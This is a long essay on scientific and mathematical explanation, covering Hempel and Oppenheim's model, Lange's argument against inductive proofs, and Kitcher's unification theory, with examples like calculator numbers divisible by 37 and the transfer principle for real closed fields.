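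The test for *fundamental* laws is stricter, because they must not refer to any particular object, such as a basket. But a specially defined word can get around this. If "ferple" means "either an apple in that basket or a sample of ferric oxide", then "everything ferple is red" is true, since the apples and ferric oxide are both red, and the sentence doesn't mention a basket. Hempel and Oppenheim therefore also require the words in a fundamental law to be purely qualitative, meaning that they can be explained without referring to any one particular object.

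The cubes of gold show that this is still not enough. The statement that they are all smaller than a cubic mile doesn't depend on any particular basket or tray, but it is true only by accident, unlike the same statement about uranium-235. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Marc Lange holds that the statement about uranium has a degree of necessity that the one about gold lacks, and that this necessity allows it to explain.

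Neither test excludes the empty generalisations that Dowek's definition admits. The one built from the neighbouring product, 7678 × 3707, is universal and follows from the ordinary laws of arithmetic, so it is a derivative law by Hempel and Oppenheim's test, as is Dowek's law about 12345679 × 9 × n. Both are also necessary, like every theorem. If only some theorems are laws, something else must distinguish them from the rest.

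### Flagpoles and birth-control pills

Even with genuine laws, a deduction can fail to explain. With the sun 27 degrees above the horizon, a flagpole 10 metres high casts a shadow about 20 metres long. We can deduce the length of the shadow from the height of the pole, the angle of the sun and the fact that light travels in straight lines:

length of shadow = height of pole ÷ tan(angle of sun)

This explains why the shadow is 20 metres long. But the equation also works the other way round:

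height of pole = length of shadow × tan(angle of sun)

We can deduce that the pole is 10 metres high from the shadow, the angle and the same laws. This deduction meets all four conditions, but the shadow isn't why the pole is that high. Aristotle found the same fault in the argument from the planets' steady light to their nearness. The example also counts against treating explanation and prediction as the same thing, because measuring the shadow is a good way to find out the height.

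Salmon, a critic of Hempel, gave another well-known counterexample. John Jones is a man who regularly takes birth-control pills, and no man who regularly takes them becomes pregnant, so John Jones does not become pregnant. The premises are true and the conclusion follows, but the pills are irrelevant. In a similar example, someone casts a spell on a glass of water, drops salt into it, and cites the spell to explain why the salt dissolved.

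The counterexamples of the pills and the spell support the generality thesis. The law that men who take the pills do not become pregnant is a special case of the law that no man becomes pregnant, and if we use the wider law, we do not need to mention the pills. This is Aristotle's method of removing features until the property disappears. The flagpole is a harder case for the thesis because both deductions use the same laws, so we cannot use generality to decide which one explains.

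In *The First Decade (1948-57)*, Salmon recalls only one major critical article on Hempel and Oppenheim's paper in the ten years after it appeared. Salmon proposed instead that an explanation must give information about causes. It can trace the events that led to the explanandum or describe the mechanism that underlies it, but it doesn't have to be an argument or include a law. This deals with both kinds of counterexample, because the pole produces the shadow by blocking the light while the shadow doesn't affect the pole, and the pills play no part in John Jones's failure to become pregnant. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* sees two legacies of Aristotle here, the requirement of causes, which Salmon kept, and the requirement of an argument from laws, which Hempel kept.

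A defender of laws could try to keep both deduction and causation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) describes how the philosopher Michael Strevens combines them. He still requires a deduction, but its steps must mirror the way the causes produce the effect, which rules out deducing the pole's height from its shadow. We then remove each premise the deduction doesn't need and weaken any that are stronger than necessary. To explain why a window broke, for example, we leave out the stone's exact weight and path, since they affect only how the window broke.

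This procedure makes explanations more general, but Strevens has to limit it. A sonic boom can also break a window, so the weakest sufficient premise would be that either a stone or a sonic boom hit it. Strevens excludes such premises by requiring that the different ways of producing the effect be physically similar. So on his account too, generality is a virtue only within limits. The idea of mirroring also remains largely intuitive, according to the encyclopedia.

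Another reply, due to Philip Kitcher, is that the deduction from the shadow belongs to a pattern of argument that unifies fewer facts.

The causal answers do not transfer directly to mathematics, where nothing causes anything. If mathematical explanation has a direction, as explanation does in the flagpole case, that direction must come from something other than causation. One suggestion is that it comes from logic, and that the instances explain the law.

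### Universal truths and their instances

"It is raining and it is cold" is true because it is raining and because it is cold. The statement's truth depends on these two facts, though they don't cause it. Philosophers call this relation *grounding* and say that the two simple facts ground the combined one. The dependence runs only one way, so it would be wrong to say that it is raining because it is raining and cold.

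Hoeltje, Schnieder and Steinberg (2013), in *Explanation by induction?*, apply the same reasoning to universal statements. "Every calculator number is a multiple of 37" covers only sixteen numbers, so it is true exactly when a long "and" statement is true: 123321 is a multiple of 37, and 321123 is a multiple of 37, and so on. Each part of an "and" statement partly explains why the whole is true, so each instance should partly explain the universal truth. They call this principle *Rule-By-Case*. They see no reason for this order of explanation to disappear or reverse when there are infinitely many instances, even if each one then contributes only infinitesimally.

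The opposite principle, *Case-By-Rule*, is that a universal truth explains its instances. The two principles are incompatible if explanation is asymmetric, meaning that when one fact helps to explain another, the second doesn't help to explain the first. So if Hoeltje and colleagues are right, the thesis that we explain a case by deriving it from a general truth gets the direction of explanation backwards.

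They don't conclude that laws are useless for explaining. When we say that Coulomb's law explains the strength of an electric field, we might mean either of two things:

- The field has this strength because all such fields obey the formula.
- The field has this strength because it is *a law* that all such fields obey the formula.

Only the first conflicts with Rule-By-Case. The second is compatible with it, because a statement's being a law may be a further fact beyond its being true in every case. Some philosophers, including David Armstrong and Fred Dretske, take laws to be connections between properties rather than general truths. But anyone who adopts this solution must then say what a law is. This is particularly difficult in mathematics, since the usual tests don't separate laws from other theorems.

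### The charge of circularity

Philosophers of physics have argued over the same problem with *Humean* theories of law, named after David Hume. On these theories, reality fundamentally consists of a vast number of particular facts, which the philosopher David Lewis compared to a mosaic. Laws are the general statements in whichever summary of these facts best balances simplicity and informativeness, and they don't control the facts. Dowek similarly prefers short programs that cover many cases.

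The objection is that Humean laws cannot explain any of the particular facts in the mosaic, since those facts are what make them laws. Loewer (2019), in *Humean Laws and Explanation*, defends Lewis by separating two kinds of explanation. A *metaphysical* explanation shows what a fact consists in. For example, a gas has a certain temperature because its molecules have a certain average energy of motion. A *scientific* explanation of an event typically uses a law to connect it to a cause, as when we say that a balloon burst because someone heated the air in it. In Loewer's view, the mosaic metaphysically explains the laws, and the laws help to explain parts of the mosaic scientifically. The account is not circular because these are different kinds of explanation.

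Lange replied with a principle that links the two kinds. If one fact scientifically explains another, then whatever grounds the first fact also scientifically explains the second. For example, the balloon's heat explains why it burst, the motion of the molecules grounds the heat, and that motion also explains why the balloon burst. But if we apply this principle to Humean laws, the explanation becomes circular again. A particular fact helps to ground the law, and the law scientifically explains that fact, so the fact helps to explain itself.

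Loewer answers that the principle holds for the balloon because heat is a cause, and whatever makes up a cause must share in its effects. A Humean law isn't a cause, so there is no reason to extend the principle to it. Loewer argues that extending it already assumes that laws govern events, which Humeans deny. The reply seems fair, but it leaves open how a law that makes nothing happen can explain why something happened. Loewer gives essentially the same answer as Hempel, that the event follows from the law and the conditions. Duguid (2021) similarly argues that Humean laws explain by showing that a case belongs to a pattern.

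This second answer avoids the circle, since a case can belong to a pattern that it helps to form. But it seems too weak to explain the calculator numbers. Someone who has worked through the table knows that 123321 belongs to a pattern of sixteen multiples of 37, and still wants to know why. A Humean could reply that the theorem about equal steps is a better summary than the table because it is shorter and more informative. That is true, but the theorem's proof also shows how the equal steps produce the factor 37.

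The dispute carries over to Dowek's main example. The law about n is supposed to explain the row of 4s, but by Rule-By-Case, the row of 4s is one of the nine facts that ground the law. If Lange's principle applies in mathematics, the row of 4s then helps to explain itself. Restricting the principle to causes, as Loewer does, would block this conclusion. But we would then need a second kind of mathematical explanation, distinct from grounding, in which laws explain their instances, and the existence of such a kind is what is in question.

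### Proofs that don't use the instance

A more direct reply to the objection about direction is that the proof of the law about n never computes the row of 4s, so the law doesn't seem to rest on that row, even if the logic of "and" suggests that it does.

Linnebo (2021), in *Generality explained*, gives this reply a theoretical basis by distinguishing two ways to explain a universal truth. Suppose that every one of Linnebo's students was born on a Monday. This could only be true because this student was, that student was, and so on. Such an explanation is *instance-based*. Every whale is a mammal, however, because being a mammal is part of what it is to be a whale. This explanation, which Linnebo calls *generic*, does not need to mention any particular whale. The fact that every natural number has a successor also has a generic explanation, because it follows from general facts about numbers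 and adding one.

If a law has a generic explanation, the facts behind the law can explain its instances without circularity. But Linnebo thinks a law can have both a generic explanation and an instance-based one. If there is a complete list of whales, the fact that each whale on it is a mammal also explains why all whales are mammals, although this explanation is far less informative. An instance-based explanation is unavailable only when there is no definite range of instances. Some philosophers think the natural numbers are like this, because any list of them can be extended. But Dowek's law about n covers only the digits from 1 to 9, so it has both kinds of explanation. The row of 4s is still part of the instance-based one, so by asymmetry the law itself can't explain the row of 4s.

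The reasoning behind the law can explain the result for the digit 4 when it is applied directly to that digit. This is the proof that remains when we remove the cut, and it is just as enlightening, although it refers to neither the other digits nor the universal statement. So the reply saves the idea that generic reasoning explains, but it creates a problem for Dowek. The universal statement records that the same reasoning works for every digit, and this doesn't seem to add anything to the explanation for 4.

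Even the shorter proof depends on general laws, however. It uses the associative law of multiplication, a × (b × c) = (a × b) × c, to get from 12345679 × 36 to (12345679 × 9) × 4, and that step is an instance of the law. If universal truths depend on their instances, the objection now applies to the associative law. An answer like Linnebo's would be that the law holds because of what multiplication is, not because of what happens with these particular numbers. But the associative law isn't one of the standard axioms for arithmetic. Mathematicians prove it by induction, and philosophers disagree about whether such proofs explain anything.

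### Adding up the first n numbers

*Mathematical induction* is a way to prove that something is true of every whole number from 1 upwards. You prove it for 1, which is the *base case*. Then you prove that if it is true of any number k, it is also true of k + 1, which is the *inductive step*. A standard example is the formula for the sum of the first n numbers:

1 + 2 + ... + n = n(n + 1)/2

For n = 1, the sum is 1, and 1 × 2/2 = 1. For the inductive step, suppose that the formula is right for k. Adding the next number, k + 1, gives

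k(k + 1)/2 + (k + 1) = (k + 1)(k + 2)/2,

which is what the formula gives for k + 1. So the formula is right for every n.

This is a valid proof, but philosophers have strong and conflicting intuitions about whether it explains the formula. James Robert Brown thinks it explains more than a picture proof would, because the passage from n to n + 1 is characteristic of the natural numbers. Gila Hanna thinks it doesn't show why the formula is true. Lange (2009) tries to settle the matter in *Why proofs by mathematical induction are generally not explanatory*, with an argument that assumes little more than that explanations can't be circular.

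Lange points out that we could just as well start from 5. The sum of the first five numbers is 15, and 5 × 6/2 = 15. The inductive step takes us upwards from there as before. To go downwards, suppose that the formula is right for k, where k is greater than 1, and subtract k:

k(k + 1)/2 − k = (k − 1)k/2,

which is what the formula gives for k − 1. So the formula is again right for every n.

According to Lange, the two proofs differ only in where they start, so if one is explanatory, both are. If the first is explanatory, the case n = 1 helps explain why the formula is true of every number, including 5. If the second is, the case n = 5 helps explain why the formula is true of 1. Two cases can't help explain each other, so Lange concludes that neither proof explains the formula. More generally, no proof by induction is explanatory if we can replace it with one that starts from a different number,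 and usually we can.

Lange concedes in a footnote that the inductive step alone might answer a different question, namely why the formula is true of all numbers or none, rather than only some. This is because the step doesn't depend on any particular starting point.

Baker (2010), in *Mathematical induction and explanation*, denies that the two proofs are equally good. The proof from 1 has two parts, while the proof from 5 needs a third, the downward step. Baker shows that the proof from 1 is the only inductive proof with just two parts. Starting from 2 also requires a downward step, and going up two numbers at a time requires two base cases. Baker compares the downward step to the spell on the water, because an explanation can do without either.

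The comparison between the spell and the downward step isn't quite right, because the rest of the explanation still works without the spell, but the proof from 5 doesn't cover the numbers from 1 to 4 without the downward step. Baker has shown that the proof from 1 is more economical, but that doesn't mean it follows the right order of explanation. Dougherty (2017), in *What inductive explanations could not be*, avoids choosing between the two proofs by arguing that they present the same explanation in different ways.

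For the sum, there may be a better reason to start from 1. The dots in 1 + 2 + ... + n stand for a rule that the first sum is 1 and each later sum is the previous one plus the next number. By definition, then, the sum of the first five numbers is the sum of the first four plus 5. A proof that starts from 1 follows this order, while one that goes downwards from 5 reverses it. This would be a reason to favour the proof from 1, much as causes settle the direction of explanation for the flagpole.

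### What Lange's argument assumes

Hoeltje and colleagues find a gap in Lange's argument. If the proof from 1 is explanatory, then the case n = 1 helps to explain the universal statement. We need a further step, from the universal statement to the case n = 5, to conclude that the case n = 1 also helps to explain the case n = 5. The obvious step is Case-By-Rule, the principle that universal truths explain their instances.

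Lange anticipated part of this objection and answered it with an example from physics. Coulomb's law explains why the electric field around a long charged wire has the strength 2λ/r, where λ is the charge per unit length and r is the distance from the wire. In doing so, it also explains why the strength is 4 when λ is 10 and r is 5. Lange thinks that whatever explains the general formula explains the particular values in the same way. Hoeltje and colleagues reply that this assumes the general truth explains the particular one.

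Hoeltje and colleagues add that with Case-By-Rule, Lange wouldn't need the proof that starts from n = 5. If the formula explains the case n = 1, then by asymmetry that case can't help explain the formula, so an inductive proof that starts from it can't be explanatory. Lange has since denied relying on Case-By-Rule, but they find no weaker principle that would support his conclusion in general. One candidate is that universal truths explain their instances only when they are laws, but then the argument would work only for theorems that are laws.

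Anyone who holds the generality thesis is committed to something like that last version. If the formula for the sum is a law, and laws explain their instances, then the formula explains why the sum is 1 when n = 1, so no proof can explain the formula by starting from that case. Those who think that general laws explain particular cases should therefore agree with Lange about induction, but those who think that the cases explain the law have no reason to.

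Hoeltje and colleagues belong to the second group, and they give a qualified defence of induction. If you know why the formula is right for 1, and why it must be right for k + 1 if it is right for k, you can work out why it is right for 2, then for 3, and so on. By Rule-By-Case, these instances explain the universal truth. A lot therefore depends on how you prove the base case and the inductive step. Someone could "prove" by induction that every number has a successor by taking that statement as a premise and deriving both parts from it, but this would explain nothing.

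Lange's argument is also a problem for proofs that don't use induction. Dowek's law about n starts from the case n = 1, the row of 1s. But we could start from the row of 4s instead, by multiplying out 12345679 × 36 by hand, dividing both sides by 4, and multiplying by n. This gives the same law. If the first proof shows that the row of 1s helps to explain the row of 4s, the second seems to show the reverse. Dowek can avoid this problem by appealing to the law for all bases, whose proof starts from neither row.

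The formula for the sum also has a proof that doesn't start from any particular case. Write the sum forwards, and then backwards underneath:

```
1  +    2    +    3    + ... + n
n  + (n − 1) + (n − 2) + ... + 1
```

Each column adds up to n + 1, and there are n columns, so the two rows together come to n(n + 1) and each row comes to n(n + 1)/2. When n = 5, the columns are 1 + 5, 2 + 4, 3 + 3, 4 + 2 and 5 + 1. Five 6s make 30, and half of 30 is 15. This proves the case n = 5 without using the sum for any other n, whereas induction reaches 5 by way of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The two-row proof also shows where the n + 1 and the division by 2 come from, while the inductive proof only confirms a formula that someone has already guessed.

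A fully formal version of this proof would still need induction, for example to show that reversing the order of n numbers doesn't change their sum. But that induction establishes a general fact about addition, and the formula comes from the pairing.

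## Is an explanation better when it unifies many results?

Kepler's laws describe how the planets move, and Boyle's law describes how the pressure of a gas depends on its volume. If we join them with "and", the joint law covers more than either, and we can deduce Kepler's laws from it by dropping the part about gases. Hempel and Oppenheim noticed that this deduction is pointless, since it explains Kepler's laws only in terms of themselves. But Newton's laws of motion and gravitation do explain them. Hempel and Oppenheim could not say in general what distinguishes the two cases, so they restricted their formal definition of explanation to particular events.

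The same trick works in mathematics. "Every multiple of 4 is even, and no whole number has the square 1800" is stronger than its first half and entails it. We could reject this statement, like some of the empty generalisations that Dowek's definition allows, because anyone who proves it has already proved the half that needed explaining. But that doesn't tell us what Newton's laws have that the joint law lacks. A natural answer is that Newton's laws *unify* the motions of planets and falling stones, while the joint law only combines separate claims about planets and gases with an "and". It is hard, though, to say exactly what unification is.

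### Fewer facts to take for granted

Friedman (1974) argued in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding* that a theory of explanation should show how explanations help us understand the world. Hempel's answer was that an explanation shows the event was to be expected. Friedman replied that a falling barometer also gives us grounds to expect a storm, without helping us understand why it comes. Another popular answer was that explanations relate unfamiliar things to familiar ones. But physicists explain the reflection of light, which is familiar, by the behaviour of electromagnetic waves, which is much less familiar. And most people are familiar with refrigerators without understanding how they work.

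An explanation can rely on facts that we don't understand. For example, it can end with the behaviour of fundamental particles, which may be a *brute* fact, meaning one that we accept without explanation. Friedman concluded that science increases our understanding by reducing the total number of brute facts.

Friedman made this precise by counting independent laws. One law is acceptable independently of another if there could be enough evidence to accept it that isn't also enough to accept the other. To test whether a law explains anything, we list its consequences that are acceptable independently of it, and count how many independent laws we need to cover everything on the list. If adding the law to the list lowers this number, the law explains the consequences listed.

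The list for the joint law contains Kepler's laws, which we can count as one, and Boyle's law. Adding the joint law leaves the number at two. The consequences of Newton's laws include Kepler's laws, Galileo's law of falling bodies and much about the tides. If we count Newton's laws as one, adding them reduces the number from at least three to one, since the rest follows from them.

Philip Kitcher objected in 1976 that Friedman's definition allows only indivisible laws to explain anything, whereas scientists often explain things by several independent laws together. Newton's laws don't count as a single indivisible law, because there could be good evidence for the laws of motion without good evidence for the law of gravitation, and the reverse. Both therefore appear on the list of independent laws that they jointly imply. That list already contains the whole of Newton's theory, so adding the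 theory doesn't reduce the number of independent laws. Under Friedman's definition, the theory then explains Kepler's laws no better than a mere conjunction that includes them does.

*Explanation = Unification?* (2022) shows how to meet this objection by changing one element of Friedman's account, but raises other objections to his use of independent acceptability. One is that a law about all bodies is equivalent to a law about bodies on Earth and a law about bodies elsewhere, and there could be evidence for one without the other. If every general law divides like this, no law is indivisible. Shaffer, in *Unification and the Myth of Purely Reductive Understanding*, questions the underlying idea, arguing that reducing many facts to a few need not bring any understanding.

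Counting brute facts is even less useful in mathematics. The table of sixteen divisions and the algebra about equal steps both depend on the ordinary axioms of arithmetic. Neither leaves us with fewer facts to take for granted, so we cannot use the count to decide which explains more.

### Counting patterns of argument

Kitcher's own theory, published in 1981 and developed in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World* (1989), counts patterns of argument instead. Two proofs can start from the same axioms and still follow different patterns. In Kitcher's view, understanding involves "seeing connections, common patterns, in what initially appeared to be different situations". He also points out that students can know all the equations of a theory and still be unable to do the exercises at the end of the chapter, because they lack the patterns of argument that go with the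 equations.

A pattern has three parts:

- A *schematic argument* is an argument with letters in place of some of its words.
- *Filling instructions* specify what may replace each letter.
- A *classification* specifies which lines are premises, which lines follow from which, and by what rules.

Kitcher's main example is genetics. In slightly simplified form, the schematic argument that goes back to Gregor Mendel is:

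1. A gene has two variants, A and a, and A is dominant.
2. Individuals with AA or Aa have trait P, and individuals with aa have trait P′.
3. The parents have the gene combinations G and H.
4. Each parent passes on either of its two variants with probability ½.
5. So the expected proportions of the gene combinations among the offspring are D.
6. So the expected proportions of the traits among the offspring are E.

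The filling instructions are to replace P and P′ with names of traits, G and H with combinations such as Aa, and so on. In the classification, the first four lines are premises, line 5 follows by the rules of probability, and line 6 follows from lines 2 and 5. If both parents are Aa, we should expect three quarters of the offspring to have trait P. The same six lines apply to any trait, in peas or people, that depends on one gene of this kind.

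Later geneticists extended the pattern to traits that depend on several genes. This added a second general law to the one in line 4. The new law was that parents pass on different genes independently of one another. But genes on the same chromosome tend to be inherited together, so geneticists replaced the second law with a blank for how closely two genes are linked. Eventually they found gene variants that parents pass on more than half the time, so the ½ in line 4 became another blank. The pattern now covered many more cases, but both general laws were gone. Kitcher remarks that in the end it is hard to find any laws about the transmission of genes. If this is right, unification can increase while laws disappear, so it can't be the same thing as derivation from ever more general laws.

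For Kitcher, a derivation explains its conclusion if it belongs to the best *systematisation* of all the statements that scientists accept at some time. A systematisation is a set of valid derivations of some of these statements from others. Whoever uses a pattern must also accept all its other valid applications, so nobody may use it to explain the path of Mars and then refuse to use it for Venus. The best systematisation derives the most conclusions from the fewest and most *stringent* patterns, where a pattern is more stringent if it is harder for an argument to fit it.

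Under Kitcher's definition, we can judge a derivation only as part of a whole body of knowledge. The generality thesis, by contrast, allows us to compare two proofs of a theorem by how general their laws are. Kitcher's definition also has no obvious place for degrees of explanation. As Valentino and Freitas describe it, only the best available explanation counts as valid, so Newton's law of gravitation stopped explaining the planets' motions when Einstein's theory arrived. Kitcher admits that physicists still explain trajectories with Newton's theory, and treats the strict version as an idealisation.

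### Generality against stringency

The calculator numbers show how the counting works. The proof about equal steps gives the following pattern:

1. The digits of N are a, a + d and a + 2d, followed by the same digits backwards.
2. So N = 1,221(91a + 10d).
3. So N is a multiple of 37.

The filling instructions tell us to replace N with a numeral, a with a digit from 1 to 9, and d with a step other than 0 that keeps all the digits in that range. The first line is a premise, the second follows by algebra, and the third follows because 1,221 is 33 × 37. Steps of 1, up or down, give fourteen numbers. Steps of 2 give ten, steps of 3 give six and steps of 4 give two. We could also have used a separate pattern for each size of step, or for each calculator number:

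| Patterns | Number of patterns | Conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| One for each calculator number | 16 | 16 |
| One for each size of step | 4 | 32 |
| One for steps of any size | 1 | 32 |

The last row does worst on stringency, though it otherwise looks like the clear winner. A pattern for steps of 1 has a fixed number where the general pattern has the letter d, so fewer arguments fit the narrow pattern. Kitcher's formal rule ranks one set of patterns above another only if the first does at least as well in all three respects, so it doesn't rank the general pattern above the four narrow ones. The same is true whenever we merge several narrow patterns into a general one, which counts as progress under the generality thesis.

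Kitcher deliberately leaves open how to weigh the three criteria. He suggests, without claiming to know, that when two systematisations have different virtues, there may always be another that has the virtues of both. That seems unlikely here, because a pattern as strict about the step as the one for steps of 1 could not also cover steps of 2.

Kitcher's account needs stringency, however, because without it the best pattern would be "α, therefore α", where α is any accepted statement. This single pattern would derive every accepted statement, so every fact would explain itself. Kitcher replies that the pattern places hardly any demands on an argument and so has little or no unifying power.

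Gijsbers (2011), in *Explanation and determination*, shows that this isn't enough. Given any respectable pattern, we can restrict "α, therefore α" so that α must be one of that pattern's conclusions. The new pattern yields the same conclusions and is at least as stringent, yet it only derives statements from themselves. Kitcher had seen this problem in 1981 and proposed rejecting any pattern that could yield every sentence if we relaxed its filling instructions. But "α is bigger than the moon, therefore α is bigger than the moon" passes this test, because however we fill it in, the conclusion is always that something is bigger than the moon.

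Gijsbers also thinks that the test excludes good explanations. For example, we might explain why a rose is red by saying that John planted it, and that if John planted it, it's red. This argument has the form "α; if α then β; therefore β", which could yield any sentence if we put no restrictions on β.

One solution is to go back to counting premises as well. In Gerhard Schurz and Karel Lambert's theory, deriving an observation from something else counts as a gain and adding a new hypothesis counts as a loss. Deriving a statement from itself then gains nothing, since we still have to accept it as a premise. But counting premises still doesn't help when we compare proofs from the same axioms.

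### Spells and shadows

Kitcher hoped that unification would also deal with the counterexamples to Hempel, such as the spell that supposedly explains why salt dissolved. Chemists use a pattern to derive the dissolving of salt from its molecular structure, and it works whether or not anyone has cast a spell. If we explained the dissolving by the spell, we would either lose the conclusions about ordinary salt or have one more pattern than we need. An opponent might instead cite the fact that the salt is *hexable*, meaning that someone could cast a spell on it. That is true of all salt, so no conclusions are lost, but the derivation doesn't need the premise, so Kitcher removes it as redundant.

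On the unification view, a flagpole's shadow doesn't explain its height, even though we can derive the height from the shadow. We normally explain a thing's size by how it came to exist and what has happened to it since, and this works for towers, mountains, animals and stars. Deriving heights from shadows as well would add a pattern of argument but no new conclusions. If we used shadows alone, we couldn't derive the heights of objects that no light falls on.

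An opponent could reply that we can derive an unlit tower's height from the length of the shadow it would cast if someone shone a light on it. Similarly, a pane of glass would cast a shadow if painted, and the lining of an embryo's gut would cast one if unrolled and lit. Kitcher responds that these are different properties, which only a long and artificial "or" can combine into one. He allows patterns to use only *projectable* predicates, roughly those that let us infer from observed cases to new ones. This restriction excludes the long "or", much as Hempel and Oppenheim excluded "ferple".

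Kitcher comes close to the generality thesis. He concludes that we explain less fundamental properties by more fundamental ones, and that the more fundamental ones are those we can use to explain more widely. He even thinks that our idea of causation comes from this, so that "the 'because' of causation is always derivative from the 'because' of explanation". Roland, in *Kitcher and the Obsessive Unifier*, discusses the worry that people who are too keen on unification will see structure in the world that isn't there, and finds Kitcher's reply unsatisfactory.

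Gijsbers offers a rival to the usual pattern of explanation that is simpler than the one based on shadows. Instead of deriving an object's present size from its origin and history, we could derive its earlier states from its final state and the changes that led to it. The known fundamental laws of physics work equally well in both directions of time. Given complete information, the backward pattern therefore covers as much as the forward one, and we can't use unification to decide which one explains. This seems a serious objection to the claim that causation comes from unification.

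The objection is less damaging in mathematics, where there are no causes to get the wrong way round. Kitcher counts it as an advantage that his theory still gives mathematical explanation a direction. A *group* is a collection of objects with an operation, such as addition, that obeys a few simple axioms. The standard axioms cover both finite and infinite groups, while another set works only for finite ones. If we started from the second set, we would need other patterns for the infinite groups, so Kitcher thinks the explanations start from the standard axioms. *Metaphysical Explanation* extends the approach to metaphysics, with the aim of accounting for explanations there without any relation of grounding. Doing without grounding would also avoid the argument that a universal truth can't explain its instances because they ground it.

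But the argument against the spell also creates a problem for the calculator numbers. The simple pattern "37 × q = N, so N is a multiple of 37" covers every multiple of 37, and we need it for numbers like 185, which have nothing to do with equal steps. The pattern about equal steps covers only some of these multiples, just as the spell covers only some of the salt. We could drop the equal-steps pattern and lose no conclusions about particular numbers.

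Kitcher could reply that division doesn't prove the theorem for all of the infinitely many arithmetic progressions, so the best systematisation needs the algebra as well. That is true, but then both derivations belong to the systematisation, and by his theory each explains why 123321 is a multiple of 37. The theory gives no reason to prefer the algebra for that number, although that preference made the example interesting.

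### A theorem borrowed from the real numbers

A similar conflict arises in research mathematics. A *field* is a number system in which we can add, subtract, multiply, and divide by anything except zero. A *real closed field* is an ordered field that shares the basic algebraic properties of the real numbers. In such a field, every positive number has a square root, and every polynomial whose highest power is odd is zero somewhere. The real numbers are one example. Another is the field of real *algebraic* numbers, which are the real numbers that solve a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. This field contains √2 but not π.

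The logician Alfred Tarski proved that all real closed fields agree on *elementary* statements, which use only addition, multiplication, order, and "for all" and "there is" applied to numbers. So if mathematicians prove an elementary statement for the real numbers, by any method, it holds in every real closed field. This is called the *transfer principle*.

For example, if a polynomial is negative at one number and positive at another, it is zero somewhere in between. For the real numbers, we can argue that the graph is an unbroken curve and the number line has no gaps, so the curve has to cross zero. This argument fails for the real algebraic numbers, which have gaps, such as at π. But for polynomials of any given degree the statement is elementary, so by the transfer principle it is also true for the real algebraic numbers.

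Another proof works the same way in every real closed field. In any such field, a polynomial is a constant multiplied by factors of the form x − r and (x − c)² + d², where d isn't zero. Factors of the second form are always positive, so if the polynomial changes sign between two numbers, some factor x − r must change sign between them. Then r lies between them, and the polynomial is zero at r. For instance, x² − 2 = (x − √2)(x + √2) is −1 at x = 1 and 2 at x = 2, and the factor that changes sign is x − √2.

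In a 1979 book quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the mathematician Gregory Brumfiel refuses to use transfer proofs and instead proves every result uniformly for all real closed fields. He accepts that a transfer proof is a logically sound way to establish a result, but says that such proofs "do not explain it, except for the special case of real numbers".

Johannes Hafner and Paolo Mancosu tested Kitcher's theory on this field of mathematics in 2008. According to the encyclopedia, they compared three methods of proof and found that the theory's verdicts contradict those of mathematicians. This can happen because the transfer principle provides a single pattern: S is elementary, S is true of the real numbers, so S is true of every real closed field. We need proofs about the real numbers anyway, so this one extra pattern is enough to carry all their elementary results over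 to the other fields. Uniform proofs, however, use different arguments for different theorems. Tarski's work also provides a mechanical procedure for deciding any elementary statement about real closed fields. This procedure gives one pattern for all the elementary theorems, but following its steps could be as unenlightening as doing the sixteen divisions.

Kitcher could decline to treat Brumfiel's objection as evidence, since Brumfiel is only one mathematician and describes it as philosophical. But Brumfiel's reason seems good. If we ask why the theorem about polynomials is true of the algebraic numbers, the transfer proof's answer depends on the absence of gaps in a different number system. His exception for the real numbers also makes sense, because there the absence of gaps is a fact about the numbers we asked about.

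The example also refutes the crudest version of the generality thesis, that the most general law always gives the best explanation. The transfer principle is an extremely general law, and we derive the theorem by applying it to a case. If the thesis were true, the transfer proof would explain more than the uniform one.

A more careful version of the thesis is still defensible. Both proofs establish the same theorem about all real closed fields, so their results are equally general, but their methods differ. The uniform proof is generic in a strong sense because each step holds for the same reason in every field. The transfer proof doesn't go through the fields one by one either, but it depends on a special property of one of them. Brumfiel's preference supports the thesis if a generic proof must treat all the cases alike. But if a generic proof only has to be a single argument about an arbitrary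 field, the transfer proof is generic too.

Lange has a similar requirement. D'Alessandro's *Mathematical Explanation Beyond Explanatory Proof* describes it as the view that a theorem can explain one of its instances only if it has a "common proof", which starts from something the cases share and treats them all in the same way. D'Alessandro objects that mathematicians call theorems explanatory before anyone has proved them. For example, Hugo Hadwiger conjectured in 1943 that t colours are enough to give linked points different colours in any network that does not contain, in a certain sense, t + 1 points all linked to one another. The case t = 4 is equivalent to the four-colour theorem. In 2016, when the conjecture was still open, the mathematician Paul Seymour presented it as a way to find the "real" reason for that theorem, though nobody knew what a proof would look like.

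D'Alessandro thinks mathematicians would still regard the conjecture as explanatory even if its cases turned out to have no common proof. That seems doubtful. Suppose someone proved it by taking the case t = 4 from the existing computer proof and proving the other cases by unrelated methods. The general statement would be true, but we would know no more about why four colours are enough.

### Unification without explanation

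Gijsbers also argues that unification isn't sufficient for explanation. Suppose all we know about a vanished town comes from a list of its inhabitants, which records their clubs and whether they were bald. According to the list, every member of the Rotary club was bald. The pattern "X was in the Rotary club, all its members were bald, so X was bald" then yields a conclusion for every member. If the club was large enough, these conclusions add more to unification than the extra pattern takes away. But being in the club doesn't explain why any member was bald. Kitcher can't object that the premise about the club is an accidental truth rather than a law, because he defines laws as the universal premises of explanatory derivations.

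Margaret Morrison's *Unifying Scientific Theories* (2000) gives examples from physics. Newton brought the planets and falling bodies under one mathematical law, but did not explain how gravity acts on them. The Jesuit Louis Castel made much the same complaint in 1734. He accepted that Newton had connected the inverse-square law with the shape of the planets' orbits, but denied that Newton had given a physical reason. Morrison argues that in other cases too, including Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, the mathematics that unifies a theory often does little to explain the physical processes. Pure mathematics doesn't describe physical processes, but the transfer principle has a comparable fault, since it connects the fields through the form of the statements and tells us little about why any particular statement is true.

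Gijsbers argues that unification isn't necessary for explanation either. In 1900, Max Planck explained the spectrum of light from hot bodies by assuming that energy comes in small packets, or quanta. This conflicted with the wave theory of light, so it broke many connections that physicists had established. Planck was unwilling to believe in quanta of light. Gijsbers thinks that if Planck had believed in them, he would rightly have considered his account a perfectly good explanation, even though it made physics less unified. In Gijsbers's view, we prefer unifying explanations only because their premises are easier to believe.

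This may be right about physics, but it can't be a complete account of explanation in mathematics. Someone who compares the sixteen divisions with the algebra about equal steps has no doubts about the premises of either. If the algebra still seems to explain more, the reason must be something other than belief.

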